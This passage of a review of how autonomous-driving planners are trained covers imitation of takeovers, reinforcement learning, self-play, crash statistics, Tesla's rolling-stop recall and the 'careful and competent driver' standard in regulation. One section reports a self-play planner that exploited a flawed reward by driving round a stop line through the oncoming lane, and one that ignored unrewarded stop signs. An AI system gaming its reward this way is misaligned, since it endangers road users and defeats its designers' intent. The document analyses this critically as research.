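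When a driver takes over from a deployed planner, the log records a situation that the planner created and how the driver got out of it. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. Each log covers the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after the takeover.

Copying these logs directly causes a problem, because drivers often intervene late. Suppose the planner heads towards a pedestrian for two seconds before the driver brakes. If the recording includes those two seconds, a planner that imitates it learns to drive at the pedestrian and then stop hard. Some takeovers are also unnecessary, and copying them discourages manoeuvres that were fine.

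Ren and colleagues therefore shift the human correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. This can also fail, since a turn made two seconds early may take the car over the kerb. They add variations of the planner's own plans as candidates and train a network to score them all. The network learns to give higher scores to trajectories close to good driving, and lower scores to what the car did in the six seconds before a takeover. A candidate replaces the recorded trajectory as the training target only within those six seconds, and only if its score is clearly higher.

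They then tested the planners in closed-loop reconstructions of other takeover scenes:

| Training | All 587 scenes | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed planner | 70.87% | 40.82% |
| Direct imitation of the logs | 75.30% | 38.78% |
| Earlier, scored corrections | 81.60% | 51.02% |

The figures are success rates. Direct imitation helped overall but made the planner slightly worse at passing obstacles, the task the parked van poses. The best version still failed nearly half of the obstacle scenes. The scenes come from takeovers, so they are much harder than ordinary driving. The surrounding traffic again followed its recorded path.

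This method needs a planner that is already making mistakes on public roads and a person ready to intervene. Qu and colleagues instead produce the mistakes in simulation, using weak drivers and scripted disturbances. A software expert labels every state along the way with the action it would have taken, so the correction is never late. However, the expert in their main experiments was itself trained by reinforcement learning with a hand-designed reward, so the quality of its labels depends on that reward.

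### DriveZero: a teacher that copies nobody

Reinforcement learning lets a planner learn from its own mistakes in simulation. *DriveZero*, a September 2026 report from Xiaomi's car division, describes a system with a teacher model and a student model. The teacher learns to drive in simulation, where it receives the exact positions of other road users. The student, which has only camera images, then learns to reproduce the teacher's trajectories. Neither model imitates human trajectories.

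The teacher starts from random behaviour in scenes taken from the nuPlan recordings. These still provide the map, the traffic and the goals, which are places the human driver went on to reach. The reward at each step is

*r* = *h* + (1 − *d*)(*g* + *q*₁*q*₂*q*₃*q*₄*q*₅*q*₆/110)

The term *h* is a penalty for a serious failure, and *d* is 1 if that failure ends the run and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal earns a single bonus *g*. Each *q* is a mark between 0 and 1 for some aspect of safety, compliance or comfort. Because the marks are multiplied, a zero on any one makes their product zero. A run has 110 steps, so perfect marks at every step add up to 1.

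In closed-loop tests on nuPlan, the teacher scored higher than a replay of the human driver in all six settings:

| Test scenes | Other vehicles | Replayed human | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Replayed | 93.53 | 95.16 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 80.32 | 94.25 |
| Test14-hard | Replayed | 85.96 | 89.97 |
| Test14-hard | Reactive | 68.80 | 89.18 |
| Test14-random | Replayed | 94.03 | 94.50 |
| Test14-random | Reactive | 75.86 | 95.00 |

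The teacher's large leads over the replayed human in reactive traffic are misleading, because the other vehicles depart from the recording while the human repeats the recorded trajectory. A real driver would react to the change. The comparison is fairer when the traffic is replayed too, and the teacher then leads by only 0.5 to 4.0 points.

The student matched the human's 94.8 on PDMS, and reached 95.3 with 237,000 additional simulated scenes. In a test with a smaller network, a student trained on the teacher's trajectories scored 93.61, slightly below the 93.92 of one trained on human trajectories. Having the teacher drive to other destinations from the same starting point raised the score to 94.41. Human recordings lack these alternatives because each one contains only the route the driver took.

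### Why 95.3 against 94.8 does not mean safer driving

The student scored higher than the human on progress, 92.5 to 87.5, but lower on safety. It scored 99.2 for avoiding at-fault collisions, 99.4 for staying on the road and 97.3 for time to collision, while the human scored 100 on all three. It caused a collision in roughly 1% of the scenes. *DriveZero* illustrates the student's advantage with scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road is clear. Some of that hesitation may be needless, but some may be a response to a pedestrian's glance or another cue that the benchmark doesn't score.

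The student also learned to predict the benchmark's scores so it could choose between its candidate plans. This is a sensible way to select a plan, but it means the planner is tested on the same quantities it was trained to predict.

The test is also far too short to measure crash risk. Its 12,146 four-second scenes total 13.5 hours, or about 540 kilometres at 40 km/h. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco by a broader count. A planner could therefore crash many times as often as people do and still have no crashes in a sample this small. A 1% crash rate across the scenes mostly reflects how the planner handles selected scenes and traffic that can't react.

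Scores don't carry over well between simulators. In HUGSIM, the student completed only 54.5% of the route on average. Look kept the perception of the driving system UniAD but replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen hand-written textbook planners. Nine of them did better than the learned planner in HUGSIM, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, compared with 31 for UniAD's own planner. But the same textbook planner scored only 81.6 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, where another of the sixteen scored 90.0.

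Xiaomi has driven a version of the teacher on a small fleet in real traffic, but *DriveZero* gives no crash figures for it.

### GIGAFLOW and driving among copies of oneself

In self-play, copies of the planner also control the other vehicles, so the traffic improves as the planner does, and nobody has to write rules for how that traffic behaves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained this way over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without human data. The planner beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks, including in recorded scenes with human drivers. The paper reports that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

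However, the planner drove those 17.5 years among copies of itself. If two cars meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one, the rule "the car heading north goes first" would work perfectly as long as every car followed it. Self-play could settle on such a rule, but a human driver heading south wouldn't know it. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play planners on real roads. GIGAFLOW's developers dealt with it by tuning nine reward terms separately and adding a lot of random variation to the simulation.

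### Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried to replace that tuning with a small set of recordings. They used a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

They first train a small network by behaviour cloning on 200 clips of nine seconds, or 30 minutes in total. This network, the anchor, then stays fixed while the planner learns by self-play. Training minimises

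*L* = *L*(reinforcement learning) + 0.075 × average of KL(anchor ‖ planner)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the planner's probabilities for its next action differ from the anchor's. It grows especially large when the planner assigns almost no probability to an action that is likely under the anchor. The average covers the states that the planner reaches, including those after its mistakes, so the anchor's influence extends beyond the recorded situations.

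Training took the equivalent of about 63 years of driving and 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers then put the planner into 10,000 new scenes from the Waymo dataset, with every other road user in log replay:

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
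| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Imitation | 52 days (full dataset) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

(The last column counts all collisions as failures, whoever caused them.)

Training with thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a model that imitated the full dataset. But the planner left the road more than twice as often as it did without human data, and its overall success rate hardly changed. Cornelisse and colleagues don't explain the increase, but the recordings may have caused it. When the researchers replayed human trajectories in their simulator, 0.8% of them counted as leaving the road, and 1.2% did after conversion to the planner's coarser set of actions. A planner drawn towards such trajectories would reproduce some of those errors.

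The remaining collisions were milder. The share of collisions with a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The anchored planner also kept longer gaps and gave way at junctions. It took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for self-play alone.

These results are still poor by the standards of real driving. An at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes is about one every 21 minutes, and the rate in the 200 hardest scenes was 2.1 to 2.8%. Some of these collisions were nearly unavoidable because replayed vehicles cut in without reacting. Planners trained directly against replayed traffic had lower rates in this test, 0.2 to 0.3%, but did worse among copies of themselves, so a low collision rate in replayed traffic partly reflects having trained in it.

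It is also unclear how much of the 30 minutes of data is human driving. The data come from the Waymo vehicle's own trajectory. Cornelisse and colleagues describe that trajectory as manual driving by experts, but the earlier comparison with driverless taxis in Phoenix attributed it largely to Waymo's software.

### Conventions from people, safety from the reward

The experiment suggests a smaller role for human data than it has in imitation. The anchor reaches its goal safely in only 37% of scenes with replayed traffic, so it can't be the source of most of the planner's skill in avoiding collisions. That skill must come from the penalty and from years of simulated practice. The recordings add preferences among the many ways of reaching a goal, such as who goes first and how long a gap to leave. Such conventions take few examples to learn, which would explain why 30 hours of data led to no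 fewer at-fault collisions than 30 minutes.

Closer imitation did not make driving safer either. The model trained on the full dataset behaved most realistically, with a realism score of 0.755 against 0.725 for the anchored planner, but its rate of at-fault collisions was more than twice the anchored planner's.

Following conventions also prevents collisions with people who expect them, so the division isn't strict. The planner can also learn bad habits from the anchor. *TerraZero* (2026), which uses self-play without demonstrations, objects that an earlier method of this type ties the planner to the recorded behaviour instead of letting it explore further.

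A more serious objection is that if the reward defines safety, every error in the reward becomes an error in the driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their reward included a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the car's own lane. The planner learned to drive round the line through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in a test simulator. Most of the others arose because that simulator defined a violation differently.

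The researchers gave no reward for halting at stop signs, and the planner generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming. In 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations observed, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The researchers' two planners scored about 30 out of 100 on one set of routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW's planner. Yet the better of the two hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's did. It had learned to avoid what the reward clearly penalised, but it exploited or ignored the rest.

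A reward as simple as Cornelisse and colleagues' leaves less to tune, but some of its trade-offs are implicit. Their training discounts future rewards by 1% per tenth of a second, so reaching the goal is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4. If a collision ends the trip, saving those 2.6 seconds is worth a collision risk of about 10%. This trade-off comes from a standard setting of the learning algorithm rather than a deliberate choice, and the anchor only partly offsets the resulting incentive to hurry.

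The reward is also −1 whether a collision scrapes a bumper or kills a pedestrian, and there is no penalty for passing a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare. If the anchor has learned close passing from the recordings, the reward does not correct it.

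## Whether typical driving is a good enough standard of safety

A planner that passes cyclists closely because recorded drivers did so is copying people who almost never hit anyone. Society lets those people drive, so it is reasonable to ask why a planner that drives the same way should have to meet a higher standard.

### The case for driving like everyone else

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites a US rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres. At that rate, someone who drives 20,000 kilometres a year will average 40 years between such crashes, and in that time they will pass thousands of cyclists and parked vans. Whatever most drivers do when passing them can't be very dangerous on any single occasion, and an engineer who replaces it with an untested rule may do worse.

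Driving habits also contain unwritten conventions. Nebot and Berrio Perez say this is a key reason systems trained by imitation can feel natural to ride in, because the planner positions the car, merges and gives way as other drivers expect. In Cornelisse and colleagues' simulations, adding 30 minutes of recorded driving to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds.

Other drivers can more easily avoid a vehicle that behaves as they expect. When one car follows another to an empty junction with a stop sign, the second driver may be looking sideways for traffic, assuming the first car will slow down and roll through. If the first car stops completely, the second may run into it. In the crash reports that California requires from developers of automated vehicles, the most common crash has long been a human driver hitting the automated car from behind.

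A high share of rear-end strikes among automated cars' crashes does not by itself show that unusual driving provokes them. A fleet with human drivers might have nine crashes, three of them caused by another driver hitting a fleet car from behind. An automated fleet covering the same distance might also have three such crashes, but only one other crash instead of six. Rear-end strikes would then make up 75% of its crashes instead of 33%, although other drivers hit it no more often. Developers also report minor bumps that private drivers often settle without reporting. To find out whether unusual driving provokes rear-end strikes, analysts would have to compare strikes per kilometre for both kinds of car on the same roads.

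### What a crash-free record can show

The low crash rate describes driving as a whole, so it doesn't show that any particular habit is safe. If a manoeuvre leads to a crash once in 100,000 times, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 recordings of it will contain no crash (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). For a manoeuvre ten times safer, the chance is about 99%. An engineer who considered the two risks equally likely, and then watched 10,000 recordings without a crash, should raise the probability of the lower risk only from 50% to 52%.

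With 95% confidence, *n* recordings without a crash rule out a crash risk above about 3/*n*. Ruling out a risk of one in 100,000 therefore takes 300,000 crash-free recordings. Siebinga and colleagues fitted their driver models to 3,279 safe lane changes, a sample compatible with a crash in every 1,100 lane changes, which would be far too high a rate. Even 300,000 recordings would cover only conditions like those recorded, so recordings made in dry daylight provide little evidence about safety in rain.

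A habit can also cause a noticeable share of all crashes without any driver having reason to suspect it. If drivers meet a stop sign every 10 kilometres, they pass 80,000 of them in 800,000 kilometres. If rolling through instead of stopping adds a crash risk of one in a million each time, it causes 0.08 crashes over that distance, or 8% of the total. Yet a person driving 20,000 kilometres a year would have to roll through stop signs for 500 years to expect one such crash. (The frequency of stop signs and the added risk are invented.)

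Other people's caution also helps prevent crashes. A driver who follows too closely avoids a collision partly because the driver ahead seldom brakes hard, and one who pulls out around a van may rely on the oncoming driver to slow down. Both manoeuvres look successful in a dataset.

### Which crashes better senses would prevent

Crash investigations provide more direct evidence about which human choices are dangerous. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) asked which crashes would remain if automated vehicles perceived hazards better than people and never drove drunk or asleep, but otherwise made the same mistakes. The three worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body wholly supported by car insurers and their associations, according to its magazine issue *Human error and self-driving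 cars* (2020).

The researchers used a national survey of 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007. The survey covered crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which an ambulance was called and at least one vehicle was towed (Mueller, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, 2022). The weighted sample represented about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. The researchers sorted the driver-related factors in the case files into five categories. They then assumed that every vehicle on the road was automated and that the sensors "worked perfectly" (IIHS, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, 2020).

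| Driver-related factors in the crash | Share of all crashes | With automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving only, such as distraction or blocked view | 23% | Prevented |
| Incapacitation, such as alcohol, illness or sleep | 10% | Prevented |
| Planning and deciding, such as speeding | 41% | Could remain |
| Execution, such as a badly chosen evasive manoeuvre | 23% | Could remain |
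| Predicting, such as misjudging a gap | 17% | Could remain |

Many crashes had several factors, so the last three rows overlap. Those rows, plus a few crashes with a vehicle failure or an unknown cause, make up the 67% that could remain. Speeding played a part in 23% of all crashes, illegal manoeuvres in 15% and following too closely in 3%. In this scenario, better senses prevent about a third of crashes, and preventing most of the rest depends on making different choices from the drivers who crashed.

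A case in Mueller's slides shows how hard it can be to separate the factors. A woman was driving downhill round a bend in the rain, near the speed limit of 64 km/h, when her car slid on standing water, crossed the road and hit a utility pole. Investigators listed her rear tyres, which had no tread left, as the critical reason and speed too high for the conditions as an associated factor. A planner that matched her speed would have kept to the posted limit and might still have crashed.

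The 33% is an estimate from a thought experiment, and it could be too low or too high. It treats a crash in which the driver looked away and was also speeding as one that could remain, although better perception alone might have prevented it. The survey also leaves out the hours after midnight, when drunk and sleepy drivers are especially common, so it probably understates incapacitation. But the estimate may be too high because no real sensor is perfect. The robotics professor Missy Cummings told Transport Topics that even one third gives the technology too much credit.

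Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of automated vehicle companies and advocacy groups, objected to the assumption that automated vehicles would share people's bad habits. In its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), PAVE argued that developers can program vehicles never to speed or break traffic laws. It added the 38% of crashes that involved those behaviours to the 34% it said better senses could prevent (the published figure is 33%), and concluded that automated vehicles could prevent 72% of crashes.

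PAVE's sum is probably too high. It adds the shares for speeding and illegal manoeuvres as if no crash involved both, and assumes that removing either would have prevented the crash whatever else went wrong. The driver on the wet bend also shows that keeping to the posted limit isn't always enough. But PAVE's reply fairly criticises headlines that presented one third as a forecast. It also supports the study's main point, because the increase from 34% to 72% comes entirely from vehicles that do not drive like typical people.

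Mueller and colleagues warned that passengers' preferences could conflict with safety, since a passenger in a hurry may want the car to speed. PAVE answered that its members would not let passengers compromise safety to that extent.

### The rolling stop that Tesla recalled

Four months after PAVE's statement, Tesla released a feature that broke a traffic law at the owner's request. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a "rolling stop" function in its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta software. The function let cars drive through all-way-stop junctions, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) without stopping.

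The function worked only if the owner had enabled it in the settings, the car was already below that speed, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less. It also required that the software detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Many people who roll through stop signs are less careful than this.

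Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and the remedy was a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla's letter to owners, says in the standard legal wording that the company had found a defect related to motor vehicle safety.

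It is impossible to tell how much the absence of crashes proves without knowing how often cars used the function. If they had rolled through a million junctions, the rule of thumb above would exclude only risks greater than about three in a million. The conditions also depended on the software detecting everyone nearby. A full stop is most useful when the software has missed someone, such as a cyclist, because it gives the car more time to notice them.

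The rolling stop may not have come from imitation. Tesla was able to switch the function off in 2022, and Nebot and Berrio Perez date its first fully end-to-end version, in which a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules, to 2024. If a neural network has learned the same behaviour from recordings, there may be no separate function to disable, and developers have to retrain the network or add a rule that overrides it.

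Tesla recalled another 362,758 vehicles in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that FSD Beta did not always follow speed limits and could behave unsafely at junctions, for example by not stopping completely.

### Current US investigations into traffic violations

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The reports mostly describe cars that ran red lights or moved into an oncoming lane. FSD requires a driver to supervise it, so the agency is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

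By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla under a standing order on crash reporting, and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for detailed data on each incident and also covers violations at railway crossings. Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand when it asked for more time, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for part of the response to 23 February. In early September 2026 the case was still at the preliminary stage and had not led to a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

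In some of these incidents, the car apparently stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction before the light turned green, which few people do. A mistake in reading the signal or choosing an action is at least as likely an explanation as copied human habits.

In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, a familiar offence among human drivers. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate, and Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the deadline at around 21 January 2027.

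Waymo is also under scrutiny. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have both opened investigations into Waymo vehicles that failed to slow or stop fully for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

### "Common and incorrect" against "rare and correct"

Mobileye uses the rolling stop to argue against planners that learn only from human driving. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by its chief executive Amnon Shashua and chief technology officer Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the company points out that end-to-end training usually maximises

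*P*(*y* | *x*)

where *x* is the preceding video and *y* is the trajectory that the human driver then took. This objective favours behaviour that is "common & incorrect" over behaviour that is "rare & correct". Their examples of the former are rolling stops, drivers who push into a queue, and reckless drivers. They say that most drivers do not stop fully at stop signs, but give no figures.

If 90% of recorded drivers roll and 10% stop, a model that gives rolling a probability of 90% has an average training loss of 0.33 (the average of −ln *P* over the recordings). A model that gives stopping a probability of 99% has a loss of 4.15, so training pushes it away from the legal behaviour and towards rolling. As with close passes of cyclists, a planner that always picks the most likely action will then roll every time.

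The presentation promotes Mobileye's approach over those of Tesla and Waymo, so the company has a commercial reason to stress this weakness, but the argument about the training objective is still right. Mobileye's proposed remedy is to use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to separate correct from incorrect behaviour. This is less convincing for the presentation's own example, because a slow roll through an empty junction with a clear view breaks none of the five RSS rules. A planner would need a separate rule for stop signs.

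Rare behaviour is also not necessarily correct. Imitating human drivers works well when the wrong behaviour is rare, such as driving the wrong way down a motorway, or when the right behaviour is common, such as stopping for a pedestrian already on a crossing. It goes wrong where most drivers share a bad habit, and the recordings have no labels to identify those cases.

Engineers can respond by screening the data, adding rules or training the planner further. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first stage of training in which the planner imitates recordings selected for good driving. If one driver in ten stops fully at a junction, a large fleet still supplies plenty of examples after engineers delete the rest. The remaining examples may differ in other ways, however. For instance, the drivers may have stopped because of traffic, and a planner trained only on such stops might still roll through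 empty junctions.

A hand-written rule is more direct. A planner can forbid any trajectory that crosses the stop line before the car has stopped, however often human drivers do this. The rule depends on the car detecting the stop sign and on engineers handling exceptions, such as a police officer waving traffic through.

Reinforcement learning after imitation can reward safety and legality directly. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect this to help planners outperform humans in rare situations, but they acknowledge that it is hard to design the reward and make the simulation realistic. The reward also has to cover stop signs, which Sisask and colleagues left out of theirs.

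All these methods can produce a planner that comes to a full stop, so the argument about common errors doesn't show that learning from people is a mistake. But with each of them, someone first has to decide that a full stop is correct.

### From what drivers do to what they ought to do

If 90% of drivers roll through a stop sign, an engineer can conclude that a planner may do the same only by adding a premise, such as that whatever most drivers do is acceptable. Courts have long rejected that premise when deciding whether someone took reasonable care.

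The best-known US case concerns two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, which each lost a coal barge in a gale off the east coast in 1928. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but in 1932 an appeals court still held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution.

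If nearly all drivers do something, that suggests it is practical and perhaps not very risky, but it does not settle whether an easy precaution would have been better. An automated car can keep a longer gap or come to a full stop without becoming impatient, so a developer who copies the human habit may be giving up a precaution the car could easily take.

In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. As an invented example, suppose a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, so a full stop that delays one passenger by two seconds costs about 1.1 cents. If an average junction crash costs $20,000 and stopping prevents one crash in a million passes, the expected saving is 2 cents and the car should stop under this test. If stopping prevents only one in ten million, the saving is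 0.2 cents, which is less than the cost of the delay. The result therefore depends on the crash risk, which is the hardest of these quantities to estimate from crash-free recordings. The calculation also leaves out the legal duty to stop, and many US states treat breaking a traffic law as negligence in itself.

Planners have more reason to copy some driving habits than others. A convention about who goes first at a narrow gap is useful because other drivers share it, so a planner should follow whatever convention is in force. The same convention would not be worth copying if everyone else gave it up. Following too closely would be no safer if every other driver did it, so the fact that it is common is no reason to copy it.

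The safest speed on a busy road depends only partly on how fast others are driving. A car that keeps to the limit while everyone else drives 10 km/h faster forces others to overtake. But a car has 21% more kinetic energy at 110 km/h than at 100 km/h, regardless of the speed of other traffic. Engineers have to weigh the risk from overtaking against the risk from speed, which they can't do from the distribution of recorded speeds alone. The law may also prevent them from choosing the higher speed.

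Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that matching human crash statistics is necessary but not sufficient. Drunk and careless drivers push up the human crash rate, and people also expect one another not to drive recklessly, even when no crash follows. They therefore also require developers to eliminate unreasonable risk and ask them to be open about which risks they consider unreasonable. The public may also demand better than average driving. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most drivers believe they are better than average, so a car that is only slightly safer than average may seem to them less safe than their own driving.

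### The same habit in a machine and across a fleet

Even a habit that is safe for people may not be safe for a planner, because the recording shows what the driver did but often omits the cue that made it safe. A driver may pass a child on the pavement at normal speed because the child has looked up and stepped back. A planner that can't interpret the glance may learn to pass at that speed whether or not the child has noticed the car. Copying people can also make a planner needlessly slow. A driver may creep out past a hedge to see the road, but an automated car with a sensor on its roof may already have a clear view.

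Faster reactions could also make some habits that are risky for people, such as following closely, safe for a machine. If two cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake equally hard, a person who responds in 1.2 seconds needs a gap of 36 metres, and a machine that responds in 0.4 seconds needs only 12.

An automated car's quick reactions may let it follow more closely, but the human driver behind it benefits more if it keeps a longer gap. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², an automated car with a 12-metre gap has to brake just as hard. With a 50-metre gap, it needs to brake at only about 4.8 m/s², which gives the driver behind more time and distance to stop.

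A fleet also drives more uniformly than people do. If 60% of drivers roll through a junction and a planner always takes the most common choice, replacing those drivers with the planner raises the share to 100%. With 10 million passes a day and an added crash risk of one in a million each time a car rolls through, rolling would then cause ten crashes a day instead of six, even though each car would be driving as most people already do.

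Cars with the same software are likely to misread the signals at a difficult junction in the same way. NHTSA found that several of the red-light incidents with FSD had happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland. Human drivers make errors at difficult junctions too, but they differ in how they read the signals.

Shared software also makes mistakes easier to correct. Tesla removed the rolling stop from its cars with an update, whereas no regulator can change the habits of 50,000 drivers in a week. Developers can also use updates to introduce better driving behaviour. A few cars that always stop fully may surprise the drivers behind them, but if most cars did so, drivers would come to expect it, and the risk of being hit from behind would be a weaker reason for rolling through stop signs.

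## Testing against a careful and competent driver

European and UN regulators compare automated vehicles with an idealised driver rather than with the way most people drive. This driver is described as "careful and competent" in British law and "competent and careful" in UN rules. According to the UK government's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, this is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. A court can apply it to one person's driving after the event, but engineers need a definition precise enough to use in a simulator before any crash has happened, and regulators have only partly supplied one.

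### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. An approved system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, assessors can simulate a competent and careful driver in the same scenario. If the simulated driver also crashes, the scenario counts as unpreventable, which in effect excuses the automated system. However, the regulation still requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

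Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria. These must take into account accident data where available, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology. Accident data and careful driving can lead to different targets, because accident data include drunk and distracted drivers.

The EU no longer compares automated parking systems with a human driver. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits vehicles to 30 km/h while they park themselves and requires them to avoid hitting anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 30 km/h needs more than 4 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, so to comply it must drive more slowly wherever someone could step out close in front of it.

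In the UK, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

### Where the UK and UN rules stand

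The UK government published its draft principles on 17 June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The government proposes a standard equivalent to careful and competent driving, not a higher one. It says that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would depart from international rules and delay deployment. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

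The ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers, and it will have to monitor whether they are. It decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets it.

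Principle 10 applies directly to planners that learn from recordings. If a developer uses human driving data to argue that a vehicle is safe, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A dataset like highD would have trouble meeting this standard because it comes from German motorways, contains many drivers who follow too closely, and can't show who was looking at a phone.

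The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver for lane keeping systems, as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Examiners already judge people against such a standard, but their judgement is hard to turn into a number that a simulator can use.

The UK consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

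A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. UN Regulation 185, the version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

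Regulation 185 requires safety at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful driver "as a general concept". According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring after release.

UN experts are also drafting guidance on how to interpret the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date. In the version summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they define the competent and careful driver. They may use a simulated reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and no approach is presumed better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore test their vehicles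 against quite different definitions, and an assessor would have to judge the definition as well as the vehicle.

### The two driver models in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 offers two driver models as guidance, and anyone can run them. Both can only brake, not steer. The regulation applies them to three motorway scenarios: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. The models differ most when another car cuts in.

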